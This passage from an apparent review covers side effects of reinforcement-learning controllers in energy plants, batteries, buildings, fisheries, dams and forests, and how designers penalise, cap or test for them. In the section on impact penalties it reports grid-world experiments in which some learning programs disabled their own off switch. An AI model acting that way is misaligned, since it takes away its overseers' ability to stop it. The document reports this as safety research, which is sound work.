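In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18% and CO2 emissions by 9%, although the reward did not include CO2. Part of the CO2 cut came from higher efficiency, since the plant needed about 3% less gas and electricity for each useful kWh.

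The trial's measure of equipment wear worsened. It appears to be the average time a heat and power unit runs before it stops, which fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4, not far above the manufacturer's minimum of 3. The reward penalised switching and short runs, but evidently not enough to keep the runs long. More starts and stops age the units sooner, and replacing them has its own environmental impacts, which the trial did not measure.

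Most of the simulated gains disappeared on the real plant. Costs were about 4% higher than under the existing rules, efficiency was lower, and the water averaged 3.5 degrees below its target. The controller cut CO2 by 24 grams per kWh in simulation but by only 4 in the real run. It had learned to keep the storage tank constantly in use, switch often between charging and discharging, and never run the second heat and power unit. This steadied the temperatures but made no use of swings in the electricity price. The researchers blame missing forecasts, the reward weights and a discount factor that undervalued later savings.

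The real run was short, and the storage tanks held different amounts of heat when each controller started. A controller that starts with a hot tank and ends with a cold one delivers some heat without burning gas for it, and dividing emissions by the energy delivered may not remove this advantage. The existing rules also produced 13 grams more CO2 per kWh in the real run than in the simulated one, over three times the gap between the two controllers on the real plant. Three days of data therefore can't show whether the learned controller raised or lowered emissions. The evidence for the temperature shortfall is stronger, because the researchers gave both controllers the same heat demand and the learned one missed the target by three times as much. These results all come from one research site, and the researchers expect further difficulties in ordinary factories.

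*Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) provides the results along with minute-by-minute prices, demand and emissions factors from August 2024 to December 2025, so outsiders can check the figures. The data also cover two other advanced controllers, one of which plans ahead using a model of the plant.

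### A home battery in Ghent

The *simulation-to-reality gap*, the difference between a controller's results in its simulator and on real equipment, was much smaller for a battery in Belgium. In *Control Policy Correction Framework for Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy Arbitrage Strategies*, Karimi Madahi, Gokhale and colleagues (2024) trained a controller on Belgian prices from 2023, then let it run an 8 kWh battery in a test house in Ghent from 21 to 28 January 2024. The controller decided every two minutes whether to charge, discharge or wait, and was rewarded only for profit. It earned 5.6 euros a day, compared with 6 euros in a simulation using the same prices.

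Karimi Madahi and colleagues give three reasons for the loss. Each decision took about ten seconds to reach the battery and take effect, which is 8% of a two-minute step. The grid operator's price feed failed for most of one night. Frequent switching between charging and discharging sometimes heated the battery, which made it less efficient.

Of these effects, only the heating matters for emissions, because it adds to the battery's losses. In the earlier arbitrage example, where the battery charges on coal power, a drop in efficiency from 90% to 85% would raise emissions by 0.06 tonnes of CO2 for each MWh sold. The simulator assumed a fixed efficiency, so a controller trained in it could not learn that rapid switching increases losses. The reward did not include wear either, and Karimi Madahi and colleagues leave a daily limit on charging cycles to future work.

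Karimi Madahi and colleagues also found and removed some strange behaviour before the trial. On a January evening, the trained policy would have discharged at prices below −400 euros per MWh, which means paying to push power into a grid that already had too much. Prices below −200 euros occurred only 3% of the time in 2023, so the controller had little training on them. The researchers trained a second network to copy the first, but required it to charge at extremely low prices, discharge at extremely high ones, and never switch from charging to discharging merely because the price fell or the battery held less energy. In simulation, the corrected policy earned 3% more than the original and 36% more than a simple buy-low, sell-high rule. They did not run the simple rule on the real battery, and they report no emissions for either controller.

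### Buildings and data centres

Most field experience comes from heating and cooling. Reinforcement-learning controllers have run the chiller plants of a university and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). They have also controlled the fans and cold-water valves in a commercial data centre (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). At Meta, a controller decides how much air to blow into the server halls (*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024). Another controller adjusted the thermostat of an occupied house in Indiana (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*,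 2025).

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 3 months at each of two sites | Rules that engineers had tuned beforehand, on alternate days | 9% and 13% of the plant's energy |
| Zhan and colleagues | 2,000 hours in total | Conventional control | 14–21% of cooling energy |
| Meta | Pilot from 2021, over a couple of years | The building software's own airflow setting | 20% of supply-fan energy, 4% of water |
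| Mulayim and colleagues | 1 month, with 23 usable days | The occupants' usual thermostat settings, in an earlier winter | 20.9% of heat-pump energy (95% interval 2.6–38.3%) |

Meta's use is the widest. According to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the company has since extended the method to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. The savings are Meta's own figures from a single pilot region, and the 20% applies only to the fans that supply the air. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so a 20% saving requires only about 7% less air. Supplying less air also reduces water use, because the system evaporates water into the incoming air on hot or dry days.

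The reward used by Zhan and colleagues subtracts the cube of each fan's speed, the opening of each cold-water valve, and penalties for air that gets too warm. Slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power by 27%, and the controller can make up for the lost airflow by opening the valve further. But chillers and evaporative cooling towers elsewhere in the building produce the cold water, and the reward accounts for their work only through the valve opening. If the designers gave that term too little weight, the controller could save fan power while the chillers used more electricity and the towers used more water.

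Luo and colleagues rewarded their controller for using as little energy as possible across the whole chiller plant. One successful strategy was to run the cooling towers harder, which supplied colder water, made the chillers more efficient and reduced the plant's total electricity use. This could increase water use, because cooling towers lose heat by evaporating water, but the net effect is unclear. A tower has to remove both the building's heat and the heat from the chillers' own electricity, so more efficient chillers leave it less heat to remove. If a building gives off 1,000 kilowatts and its chillers draw 200, the tower sheds 1,200. If colder water cuts the chillers' draw to 180, the tower sheds 1,180. However, colder water also gives up more of its heat by evaporation and less by warming the air, which increases water use. Water use would have to be metered to determine which effect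 is larger, and the savings that Luo and colleagues report at the two sites are for energy.

Part of the saving in the Indiana house came from heating it less. On a cold day, the learned controller used 79.4 kWh, compared with 92.9 kWh under the usual settings, partly by keeping the rooms one or two degrees cooler than the occupants wanted. They reported discomfort three times. Underheating a house is a poor way to cut emissions if the occupants respond by switching on an electric heater or switching off the controller. The interval around the 20.9% saving is also wide enough to include almost no saving. Even so, a month is long for this kind of trial. Mulayim and colleagues count four earlier field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, lasting 43 days in total.

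A trial that covers only part of a building can also overstate savings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, simulate a controller that heats one quarter of a small building during a cold snap and lets it cool slightly. For each degree it cools, that quarter loses 45 watts less heat to the outdoors and draws 90 watts more from neighbouring rooms. Its heating demand falls by 135 watts, but the neighbouring rooms' demand rises by 90, so the building saves only a third of what the trial would measure. Over five days, the apparent saving is $1.83, but the whole building saves only $0.62.

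Khabbazi and Kircher found that 46 of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings described trials that controlled only part of a building, and that none of the 46 accounted for heat flow between that part and the rest. The extra heating this can cause in neighboring spaces is a small-scale side effect. The trials by Luo and by Mulayim and colleagues avoid this problem because they controlled the cooling or heating of entire buildings.

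Training on real equipment avoids the simulator but creates other problems. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from the old rules, which had made nearly the same choices every day, so the network learned to predict energy use from conditions such as the weather and to ignore the controller's settings. They got better results by training only on data from the learned controller, which had tried a wider range of settings on the live plant. To keep these trials safe, they worked with the building managers to write 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings. These limits could not prevent harms that nobody had listed. The managers had never had to state their requirements so precisely, and some of the first limits contradicted each other.

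Mulayim and colleagues also trained their controller without a simulator, but it developed a different fault. It planned how much power the heat pump should draw, but the thermostat accepted only temperatures, so the real power often differed from the plan. As the controller kept learning from the mismatched data, its model of the house came to imply that sunshine cools the rooms. The controller still saved energy, which shows that a controller can perform well on its main measure while relying on a wrong model of its surroundings.

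Researchers disagree about whether the best-known case, the system DeepMind built to cool Google's data centres, counts as reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* includes it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* excludes it until a public primary source shows that it learned by reinforcement and was not a form of predictive control. Either kind of system can have the same side effects. Luo and colleagues, some of whom work at Google and DeepMind, say their own algorithm is similar to the data-centre one. Every five minutes, their algorithm generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discards those likely to break a limit, and usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The economics survey describes their work as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout.

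The field results are encouraging for emissions mainly because these controllers are rewarded for saving energy. A chiller plant that uses 10% less electricity will almost always cause less CO2, whichever power station supplies it. Controllers that run batteries for profit or dams for income lack this protection, because they move electricity or water from one hour to another rather than saving energy. These cases, where reward and environment are most likely to conflict, also have the least field evidence.

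### Harm traced to a learned controller

The documented harm in these trials was to people and equipment. The water in Darmstadt ran too cool, the house in Indiana was uncomfortable, and the battery in Ghent sometimes overheated enough to lose efficiency. Environmental harm would have been much harder to notice, because the Ghent trial reported profit but not emissions, and the Darmstadt trial measured CO2 too briefly to detect a small change.

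In Darmstadt, a safeguard returns control to the old rules when the temperature in the storage tank leaves its safe range. A controller that kept the tank at the right temperature but burned more gas than necessary would never trigger this safeguard, and it could run for years without anyone recording a fault.

Tracing damage to a controller also requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. When a battery run for profit raises emissions, the extra CO2 comes from another company's power station. Nobody there would report an incident, because the station was meeting demand as usual. An analyst would have to work out which plants responded to the battery and how the previous controller would have traded in the same hours.

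Damage below a dam is easier to see, since people notice stranded fish and the release log records when the water dropped. But human operators also hold water back for the evening price peak, so the log alone could not prove that the learned policy caused the damage. These trials therefore can't establish whether a learned controller has already caused environmental damage somewhere. An operator could begin to find out by recording, with each action, what the old controller would have done.

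## Can a better reward or a limit on the controller prevent the harm?

Designers can penalise the controller for a specific harm, cap that harm, let people choose between several trade-offs, or penalise any change to the surroundings. They can also return control to an older rule when a reading leaves its safe range. These methods all reduce some harms, at least in simulation, but none protects anything that both the reward and the simulator leave out.

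### Charging for the harm

The simplest remedy subtracts the harm from the reward at a fixed price, w:

reward = profit − w × harm

In the earlier battery example, each MWh bought on coal power and sold in the evening earned 24.7 dollars and added 0.66 tonnes of CO2. If w is 50 dollars per tonne, the emissions penalty is 33 dollars, which exceeds the profit, so the controller doesn't trade. But if the evening price rises from 60 to 80 dollars, the profit rises to 44.7 dollars and the controller trades again. On an evening when power sells for 500 dollars, w would have to exceed 705 dollars per tonne to prevent the trade. A weighted sum converts profit and harm into the same unit, so a large enough profit can always outweigh a given amount of harm.

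For CO2, this is arguably how it should work. One tonne does about as much damage as another, so if w matches that damage, the controller trades only when the gain exceeds the harm. A fixed price suits a fish population much less well, because it charges the same for the last hundred spawning salmon as for a hundred out of a million. Designers can make the price rise as the population shrinks, but they then have to know how steeply. (The −100/t penalty in the simulated fisheries did the opposite and became cheaper every year.)

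Designers often choose reward weights by trial and error. *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction* (2026) uses a reward with three weighted terms, for CO2, for drivers getting the charge they need, and for sending power back to the grid unnecessarily. It uses the weights that gave the most balanced results among several configurations. For batteries in buildings, *MERLIN* (2023) tried combinations of weights on electricity price and carbon in six simulated buildings, three times each, and kept the one that scored best. Neither method estimates the damage that a tonne of CO2 does. Weights chosen this way also depend on the prices at the time. If electricity prices double, the same carbon weight counts for half as much relative to electricity cost.

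In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a heat pump in a house in Brussels. The reward subtracted the energy used and a weight, w, times the number of degrees by which the house was too warm or too cold. Discomfort here plays the role of environmental damage. They tried 12 weights from 0.02 to 2, and most of the change in energy use came between 0.05 and 0.4. Above that range, avoiding one more degree-hour of discomfort took up to about a hundred times as much energy. A designer who tries only one weight can't tell where it falls on this curve.

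### Capping the harm

A cap fixes the amount of harm instead of its price. The controller's task becomes:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total harm ≤ d

The usual training method still uses a penalty weight, but adjusts it automatically. The learning algorithm maximises reward − λ × (harm − d), where d is the limit on harm and λ is the penalty weight, called the *Lagrange multiplier*. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that λ rises while the controller breaks the limit and falls while it keeps to it. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) points out that if λ is held fixed, the problem is the same as maximising an ordinary weighted reward. When λ is adjusted, it can keep rising during training until the penalty for breaking the limit outweighs the extra reward.

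If the battery on the coal grid is limited to 100 tonnes of CO2 a month, it can sell about 150 MWh in that time, and the controller will learn to save that energy for the most profitable evenings. High prices change only the timing of its emissions. However, the limit gives the controller no reason to emit less than 100 tonnes, and λ falls towards zero whenever emissions are below that.

A limit on expected harm has a weakness, because it applies to an average over many simulated runs. If a dam's controller may leave the riverbed dry for an average of 10 hours a year, it can meet this limit by keeping the river flowing for nine years and drying it out for 100 hours in the tenth, which could kill most of the young fish. In a fishery, a limit of 0.02 collapses per run allows 2 of every 100 simulated lakes to collapse, but a manager with only one lake can't average its collapse with the outcomes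 of other lakes. Future damage is usually discounted too. With a yearly factor of 0.99, damage in year 100 counts only 37% as much as the same damage today.

Setting the limit to zero removes the averaging problem, because average harm can be zero only if no run does any harm. Liebeskind and colleagues set a zero limit on discomfort, but no policy could meet it, since the house sometimes started too warm and the heat pump could not cool it. The method then behaved like a weighted reward with a very large weight. Compared with the largest of the 12 weights, it reduced discomfort further and changed energy use by 7 to 33%. A dam's controller would face the same problem in a drought, when no schedule of releases can keep the river at its minimum flow.

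Another option is to limit the worst outcomes. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* trains its controller to predict the whole range of possible totals instead of only their average, so a designer could in principle limit the worst 5%. But rare collapses may hardly appear in training, and the controller would then underestimate them. Any such limit also holds only as well as the simulator matches reality. In Darmstadt, the controller stayed close to its target temperature in the simulator but not in practice.

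### Training for several goals and letting people choose

Designers can train many controllers, each with a different weight, and show people the results. The useful controllers form a *frontier*, the set of policies that no other policy beats on one measure without doing worse on another. A manager could then see, for example, how much timber income each extra cubic metre of deadwood costs.

Liebeskind and colleagues drew such frontiers for their house. The curves from two learning algorithms and a conventional planning method lay close together, and at the largest weight the three differed by at most 2% in energy use. This result qualifies the advice from Zetto and colleagues, who found that extra reward terms made a grid controller perform worse, because it shows that a second goal doesn't have to worsen performance. But the house was a simple case, and the researchers ran a separate search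 of 128 trial settings for each weight and learning algorithm. Training one controller to handle every weight takes less computation but is riskier. The standard *BoreaRL* controller, for example, failed to protect permafrost even with all the weight on it. A manager who chose from a frontier built on such a controller would overestimate how much of the other goal must be given up for protection.

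Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose that a fishery has only three possible policies, scored out of 10:

| Policy | Catch | Seabirds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 10 |

If seabirds have weight w and the catch has 1 − w, policy B scores 5 whatever w is. Policy A scores 10 − 9w and policy C scores 1 + 9w, so one of them always scores at least 5.5. No weight will produce policy B, although many people might prefer it. A similar problem may explain why a small rise in Gnista's deadwood price moved the controller from regular harvests to almost none.

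A controller that maximises the catch while keeping seabirds at 5 or more can find policy B. But if this limit applies only to the average across runs, a controller that follows A in half of its runs and C in the other half beats B, averaging 5.5 on both catch and seabirds. Each real sea would then have either a large catch or many seabirds, but not both.

Lindner and colleagues describe an approach by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein that learns a separate reward for side effects and improves it while staying close to the best policy for the main task. This suits fisheries because the growth curve is nearly flat near its peak, so leaving a few more fish in the water reduces the catch only slightly. In the earlier three-species sea, allowing a 1% loss of catch lets the controller keep each fish stock at 0.55 of its carrying capacity instead of 0.5. The predator's growth would then rise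 from 0.5% a year to about 1.5%.

These methods leave the choice of a point on the frontier to whoever runs the controller. A regulator might choose one in the middle, while a battery owner might choose the most profitable one. Neither can take account of a harm that nobody measured when drawing the frontier.

### Penalising any change to the surroundings

The remedies above need someone to name the harm. An impact penalty is an attempt to avoid this by penalising change in general. Lindner and colleagues write the common form as

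reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, comparison state)

where d measures how different the two states are, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers have mostly tested three versions, in grid worlds (puzzles on a small board of squares) and in one larger game.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes *relative reachability*, which measures how many future states the controller has put out of reach. It compares how easily the controller could reach each possible state from the current state and from the comparison state, then averages the losses. Suppose a pond has ten possible states, six of them with trout. If the controller kills the last trout, it can no longer reach those six, so the loss is 6/10, or 0.6. If it only reduces the number of trout and they can recover, the loss is zero, or slightly more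 in a version that also counts recovery time.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in the ability to achieve other goals:

1. The designer creates some extra reward functions at random. None of them has to represent anything that people want.
2. During training, the algorithm learns how much of each extra reward the controller could still collect after each possible action.
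3. For each action, it compares these amounts with the amounts available after doing nothing.
4. It averages the differences, ignoring their sign, multiplies the average by λ and subtracts the result from the task reward.

Suppose doing nothing leaves 10 and 6 points available on two extra rewards, and felling a stand of trees leaves 4 and 9. The absolute differences are 6 and 3, which average 4.5, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty for felling is 2.25 points. The penalty is based on the idea that serious damage affects many goals at once, probably including the one the designers forgot.

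*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes a *future task* reward, which gives the controller a bonus for remaining able to carry out randomly chosen later tasks. The controller gets no bonus for tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

Turner and colleagues tested in five grid worlds whether a program could reach its goal without side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner or disabling its own off switch. An ordinary learner succeeded in two of the five, relative reachability in three, and attainable utility preservation in all five, with as few as five random rewards. But the version that succeeded in all five had a perfect model of the grid world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without the model disabled the off switch, because most of the effect came after the step being compared.

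In experiments, the future-task method with an exact calculation caused no side effects in any puzzle where it could run, but it ran out of memory on a larger puzzle with three boxes. An approximate version handled that puzzle and averaged about one side effect per run, compared with three for an ordinary learner.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The program earned points for building or removing certain cells, and they separately measured the damage to green cells, which the reward ignored. They compared the method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

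| Task | Damage, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a method given no information about green cells, but the benefit varied widely between tasks, and the researchers tested each program on the boards it had trained on. They also tried a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting board. This prevented more damage than their method in the second and third tasks, but when new cells kept appearing, the program wandered and usually received no reward.

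### Why impact penalties are hard to use in ecosystems

An ecosystem is more like the task with new cells, because it changes whether or not anyone acts. The choice of comparison state therefore matters a great deal. The grid-world researchers tried three, each of which can go wrong:

| Comparison state | Fault in the grid worlds | Possible equivalent in a forest |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The program took a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it | The controller keeps clearing saplings so that a meadow never becomes woodland |
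| The state if the program had never acted | It saved a vase, collected the reward, then put the vase back where it would break | It saves a stand from fire, then fells it because the stand would have burned |
| The state if it had skipped only its latest action | Without looking ahead, it ignored harm that came later | It drains a bog, then treats the drying peat as normal from the next year on |

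The grid-world results favour the third comparison, combined with a simulation of what happens later. But in the future-task study, Krakovna and colleagues show that it can still fail. In their example, a program opens a door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the program closes it. The program receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and leaving the door open adds no further penalty, so it has no reason to close the door. A forest controller could likewise have no reason to block a drainage ditch after digging it.

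In a fishery, the third comparison can also penalise the catch itself. Suppose the stock has r = 0.3 and K = 100,000 tonnes, as before, and d is the difference in tonnes of fish. If boats take 7,500 tonnes from a stock of 50,000, they leave 7,500 tonnes fewer than if they had stayed in port that year, but they could repeat this catch for ever. Taking 7,500 tonnes from a stock of 15,000 gets the same penalty, although repeating that catch would wipe out the stock within four years.

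Relative reachability does distinguish them, because it penalises extinction heavily, but it penalises anything less only lightly. A stock reduced to a tenth of K could return to half of K after eight years without fishing. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, that delay makes the half-K state only 8% less reachable. Leaving predators hungry for eight years would incur an equally small penalty.

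The meaning of "doing nothing" is also often unclear. For a dam, it could mean keeping the gates as they are, shutting them, or removing the dam. Lindner and colleagues add that doing nothing can be disastrous for a system that needs continuous control, such as a car on a motorway. The simulated power grid that Zetto and colleagues used soon failed when nobody intervened, so a penalty that compared each action with doing nothing would measure how far the result differed from a blackout.

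Even with a good comparison, an impact penalty doesn't distinguish harm from improvement. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of its waste. The controller could choose a reaction that makes a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that makes more waste, all of it harmless. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, so a controller that rebuilt an overfished stock could incur a penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) penalises only negative changes. Turner and colleagues counted gains on purpose, because a program that avoids shutdown is more able to achieve its goals, and a penalty on losses alone didn't stop it from disabling its off switch. A quota controller can't reach its own off switch, so penalising only losses seems better for a fishery.

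The biggest obstacle is that a fishery has to catch fish and a timber company has to fell trees. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this problem in 2018 with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They propose setting the penalty's weight, λ, so that a large reward for the task outweighs the penalty but a small convenience does not. This brings back the weakness of a weighted sum, since a valuable enough catch can outweigh any penalty. A workable λ may also be hard to find. In SafeLife, the program stopped moving when λ was high. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers λ step by step may go straight from a controller that does nothing to one that does harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ during use and offers guarantees on how often violations occur, but someone still has to define a violation.

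An impact penalty applies only to changes that the controller's model includes. If a battery's simulator contains prices but no power stations, any extra coal smoke the battery causes changes nothing in the model, so the penalty for it is zero.

### Handing control back to a conventional rule

A fallback rule works during operation, whatever reward the controller trained on. At each step, a monitor checks some reading m, such as a temperature or the size of a stock:

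- if m is within its limits, the learned controller chooses the action
- otherwise, a conventional controller chooses it

The Darmstadt plant has a safeguard of this kind for its storage tank. A fallback would also suit the learned fishing policy that fished heavily when the stock was close to extinction. Closing the fishery automatically below a set stock size would prevent this without retraining the policy. Amodei and colleagues suggest a related idea for training, which is to start from a policy known to be safe, even if it is not the best, and improve it.

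A fallback protects only what it monitors. In the hydropeaking example, a monitor that checked the daily average flow would never switch the controller off. A monitor that checked the flow every hour would switch it off, but designers would have to know that hourly flow matters.

A fallback can also act too late. Heating water back to 70 °C takes minutes or hours, but a fish stock with r = 0.3 that has fallen to 5% of K needs 11 years without fishing to return to half of K. With r = 0.03, it needs about a century. The limit for a slow-growing species therefore has to be much higher, so the conventional rule will apply more often.

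Handing control back to the conventional rule protects the river or the fish only if that rule does less damage than the learned one. It may do the same damage, since human operators also practise hydropeaking and a fixed fishing rate can also empty a stock.

### Can designers list every harm?

One view is that better specification is enough. Amodei and colleagues mention the position that each designer is responsible for including side effects in the objective, though they prefer to look for general solutions. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) accept that explicit penalties can be sufficient for systems used in a narrow range of settings. A battery or a single lake is such a setting. Experts also already know most of the harms described so far. Ecologists knew that cod eat capelin and that beetles need thick logs long before anyone trained a controller. Designers left these things out because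 they were hard to model or because nobody paid for them, and a general penalty would not fix either problem.

Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 study that nobody can write a penalty for an effect they don't know about, and that more capable systems will be better at finding gaps in a handwritten list of penalties. Gnista's deadwood price is a mild example of such a gap, since it counted only volume and produced no thick logs. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, adding one attribute to the reward does nothing for those still missing, which suggests that such gaps matter.

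Impact penalties can protect an animal that nobody thought to put in the reward, but only if the simulator includes it. In these three sectors, it usually doesn't. If a fishery model leaves out skates, a price, a cap or an impact penalty won't protect them. For now, designers will probably prevent more damage by adding the harms they already know about to the reward and revising it when surveys of the real sea, river or forest reveal others.

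## Which tests reveal costs that the reward leaves out?

Designers can penalize a harm in the reward only after someone has found it. Simulators make the search easier because researchers can record anything the program computes, repeat the same year under a different controller, and simulate a century overnight. Trials on real equipment, rivers and forests are slower and allow fewer comparisons, but only they can reveal harms that the simulator omits.

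### Recording what the reward omits

The simplest test is to freeze the policy, run it, and log unrewarded measures alongside the reward. These could be CO2 emissions for a battery, hourly downstream flow for a dam, or the volume of thick dead logs for a forest. This reveals any side effect that the simulator already computes.

General measures of success, such as how long a grid keeps running, are a poor substitute for measuring the omitted costs directly. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares controllers trained on different rewards for a simulated grid of 14 substations. The controllers collected significantly different rewards but kept the grid running for about the same time. In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained five controllers to run a simulated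 grid of 36 substations. All 75 main test runs reached the 3,000-step limit, so survival time couldn't separate good runs from bad ones. The researchers also recorded overloaded lines and the average charge in the grid's storage, but the reward already penalises both. They could have estimated CO2 emissions too if they had assigned a fuel to each controllable generator, since the controller sets those generators' output at every step.

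Whether a test reveals a cost also depends on the statistic it reports. Suppose a fish stock stays at 0.5 of its natural size for 190 years and falls to 0.05 for ten. Its average over the 200 years is 0.48, which looks healthy, but the minimum of 0.05 shows the near-collapse.

This test misses any harm that nobody thought to log or that the simulator doesn't model. For example, a battery simulator that replays a list of prices doesn't model CO2 emissions, so the test can't record them.

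### Comparing with a tuned rule and with doing nothing

Logged numbers need a baseline, because a controller that causes 500 tonnes of CO2 may be better or worse than the one it replaces. Weak baselines are common. In the dam problem that Salaorni and colleagues built, one of the four simple rules used as baselines releases a random amount of water and another always releases the maximum. The benchmark also contains records of human operators' decisions, which would have been harder to beat.

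Hu and colleagues tested several hand-written rules on the grid that their controllers learned to run, and the results show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Rule | Average steps survived, out of 3,000 |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 32 |
| Match generation to a forecast of demand | 679 |
| Match generation to the true demand | 2,106 |
| Match true demand, and steer the storage towards half full | 3,000 |

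The learned controllers also survived for 3,000 steps, much longer than the first three rules but no longer than the last, which adds one short formula for the storage.

A fair baseline should have the same information and as much tuning as the learned controller. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark of simulated buildings, uses an automatic search to tune its conventional heating controllers, but only for holding the temperature, with no penalty on energy use. These controllers also share settings across buildings of the same type and climate zone, while the learned controllers train on each building separately. A comparison of energy use would therefore show little about what a conventional controller could achieve if it were tuned to save energy.

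Comparing a learned controller with a conventional rule misses any harm that both cause. If a learned dam controller and a human operator both hold water back for the evening peak, the difference between them is close to zero, even though the riverbed dries out every day. Comparing with no action reveals this damage. Suppose a lake would hold 100 tonnes of walleye if nobody fished, 50 under the present rule and 45 under the learned policy. Fishing under the learned policy reduces the stock by 55 tonnes, 5 of which result from replacing the present rule. The 5-tonne difference helps a manager choose between the two policies, but a biologist worried about the birds that eat walleye needs to know the total reduction.

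### Giving every policy the same random events

Random variation between episodes can hide a small loss in yield. In the walleye simulations, one episode may contain many years with unusually large numbers of young fish and another only a few, and Montealegre-Mora and colleagues note that this productivity drives the yield of every policy. The optimised precautionary rule averaged a yield of 252.8 and the learned policy 250.3, but each varied by about 23 to 25 between episodes. If the two policies faced different random years, the 95% interval for the gap after 500 episodes runs from −0.4 to 5.6, so the gap could be due to chance alone.

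If both policies face the same random years, they have good and bad episodes together, and most of the luck cancels when one yield is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where σ_A and σ_B are the two spreads and ρ is the correlation between the yields. If ρ were 0.95, the interval after 500 episodes would shrink from ±3.0 to ±0.7. Getting the same precision without shared events would take about 18 times as many episodes. The same saving applies to unrewarded measures, where a difference of 1% in the fish left for predators may matter more than 1% of the catch. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues gave every policy the same random years in the single long episode that they plotted for comparison. Hu and colleagues did it throughout their tests, with the same demand and the same wind and solar output for every controller.

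If researchers apply the same list of forest fires to every policy, a forest planted with flammable conifers burns no more often than one planted with birch, so the test hides the added fire risk. They can avoid this by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for each year, using the same numbers for every policy, and simulating a fire whenever the number is below that stand's own chance of burning. The fires can then differ between policies even though the random numbers are the same.

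Testing controllers on the same events makes their differences easier to see, but if the shared years don't include a drought, the test can't show how any controller handles one.

### How many clean runs rule out a rare collapse?

If a policy has a chance p of causing a collapse in each episode, the chance of seeing no collapse in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 3%, the chance of seeing no collapse in 100 episodes would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. At the usual 95% confidence level, 100 episodes without a collapse therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the limit for any n, which is roughly 3/n.

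| Clean episodes | Highest collapse rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Montealegre-Mora and colleagues compared methods on four simulated fisheries, with 100 test episodes per method. Alberta manages roughly 30 walleye lakes by quota. If each lake had a 3% chance of collapse, independent of the others, there would be a 60% chance that at least one would collapse. Salaorni and colleagues tested dam control on 13 separate years. Even if the river had never run dry in those tests, the policy could still dry it out in one year out of five.

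A rate also needs a stated period, because the same policy can look very different per year and per episode. An episode in the simulated fisheries lasts up to 200 years, so 3% over a full episode is about 0.015% a year.

If one collapse occurs, ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 4,700 episodes instead of 3,000. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a policy that collapses in 1% of episodes from one that collapses in 2%, researchers need about 2,300 episodes of each, unless both policies are tested on the same random events.

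The formula assumes that the episodes are independent. The 75 runs by Hu and colleagues combined five trained policies, five random scenarios and three qualities of information about demand. For estimating how often a new scenario would cause a blackout, the sample size is only five, and five scenarios without a blackout are still consistent with a rate as high as 45%.

Most of these simulators can run 3,000 episodes without much computing time. At 200 years each, the episodes total 600,000 simulated years, a tenth of the 6 million used to train each walleye controller, and that training took less than two hours on one graphics processor. Power-flow simulators are slower, so longer tests on them may be expensive.

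Researchers can also start episodes in a rare state rather than wait for one to occur. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues ran 500 simulations of 30 years each, all beginning with a year of exceptionally many young walleye, and plotted each policy's results alongside those for an unfished lake. Starting from a stock close to extinction would have exposed the heavy fishing at very low stock sizes that their learned policy showed in an earlier study. This design shows what the controller does in a crisis but not how often it gets into one. Running more episodes will not reveal a collapse whose cause, such as a disease, is missing from the simulator.

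### Widening the boundary and running for longer

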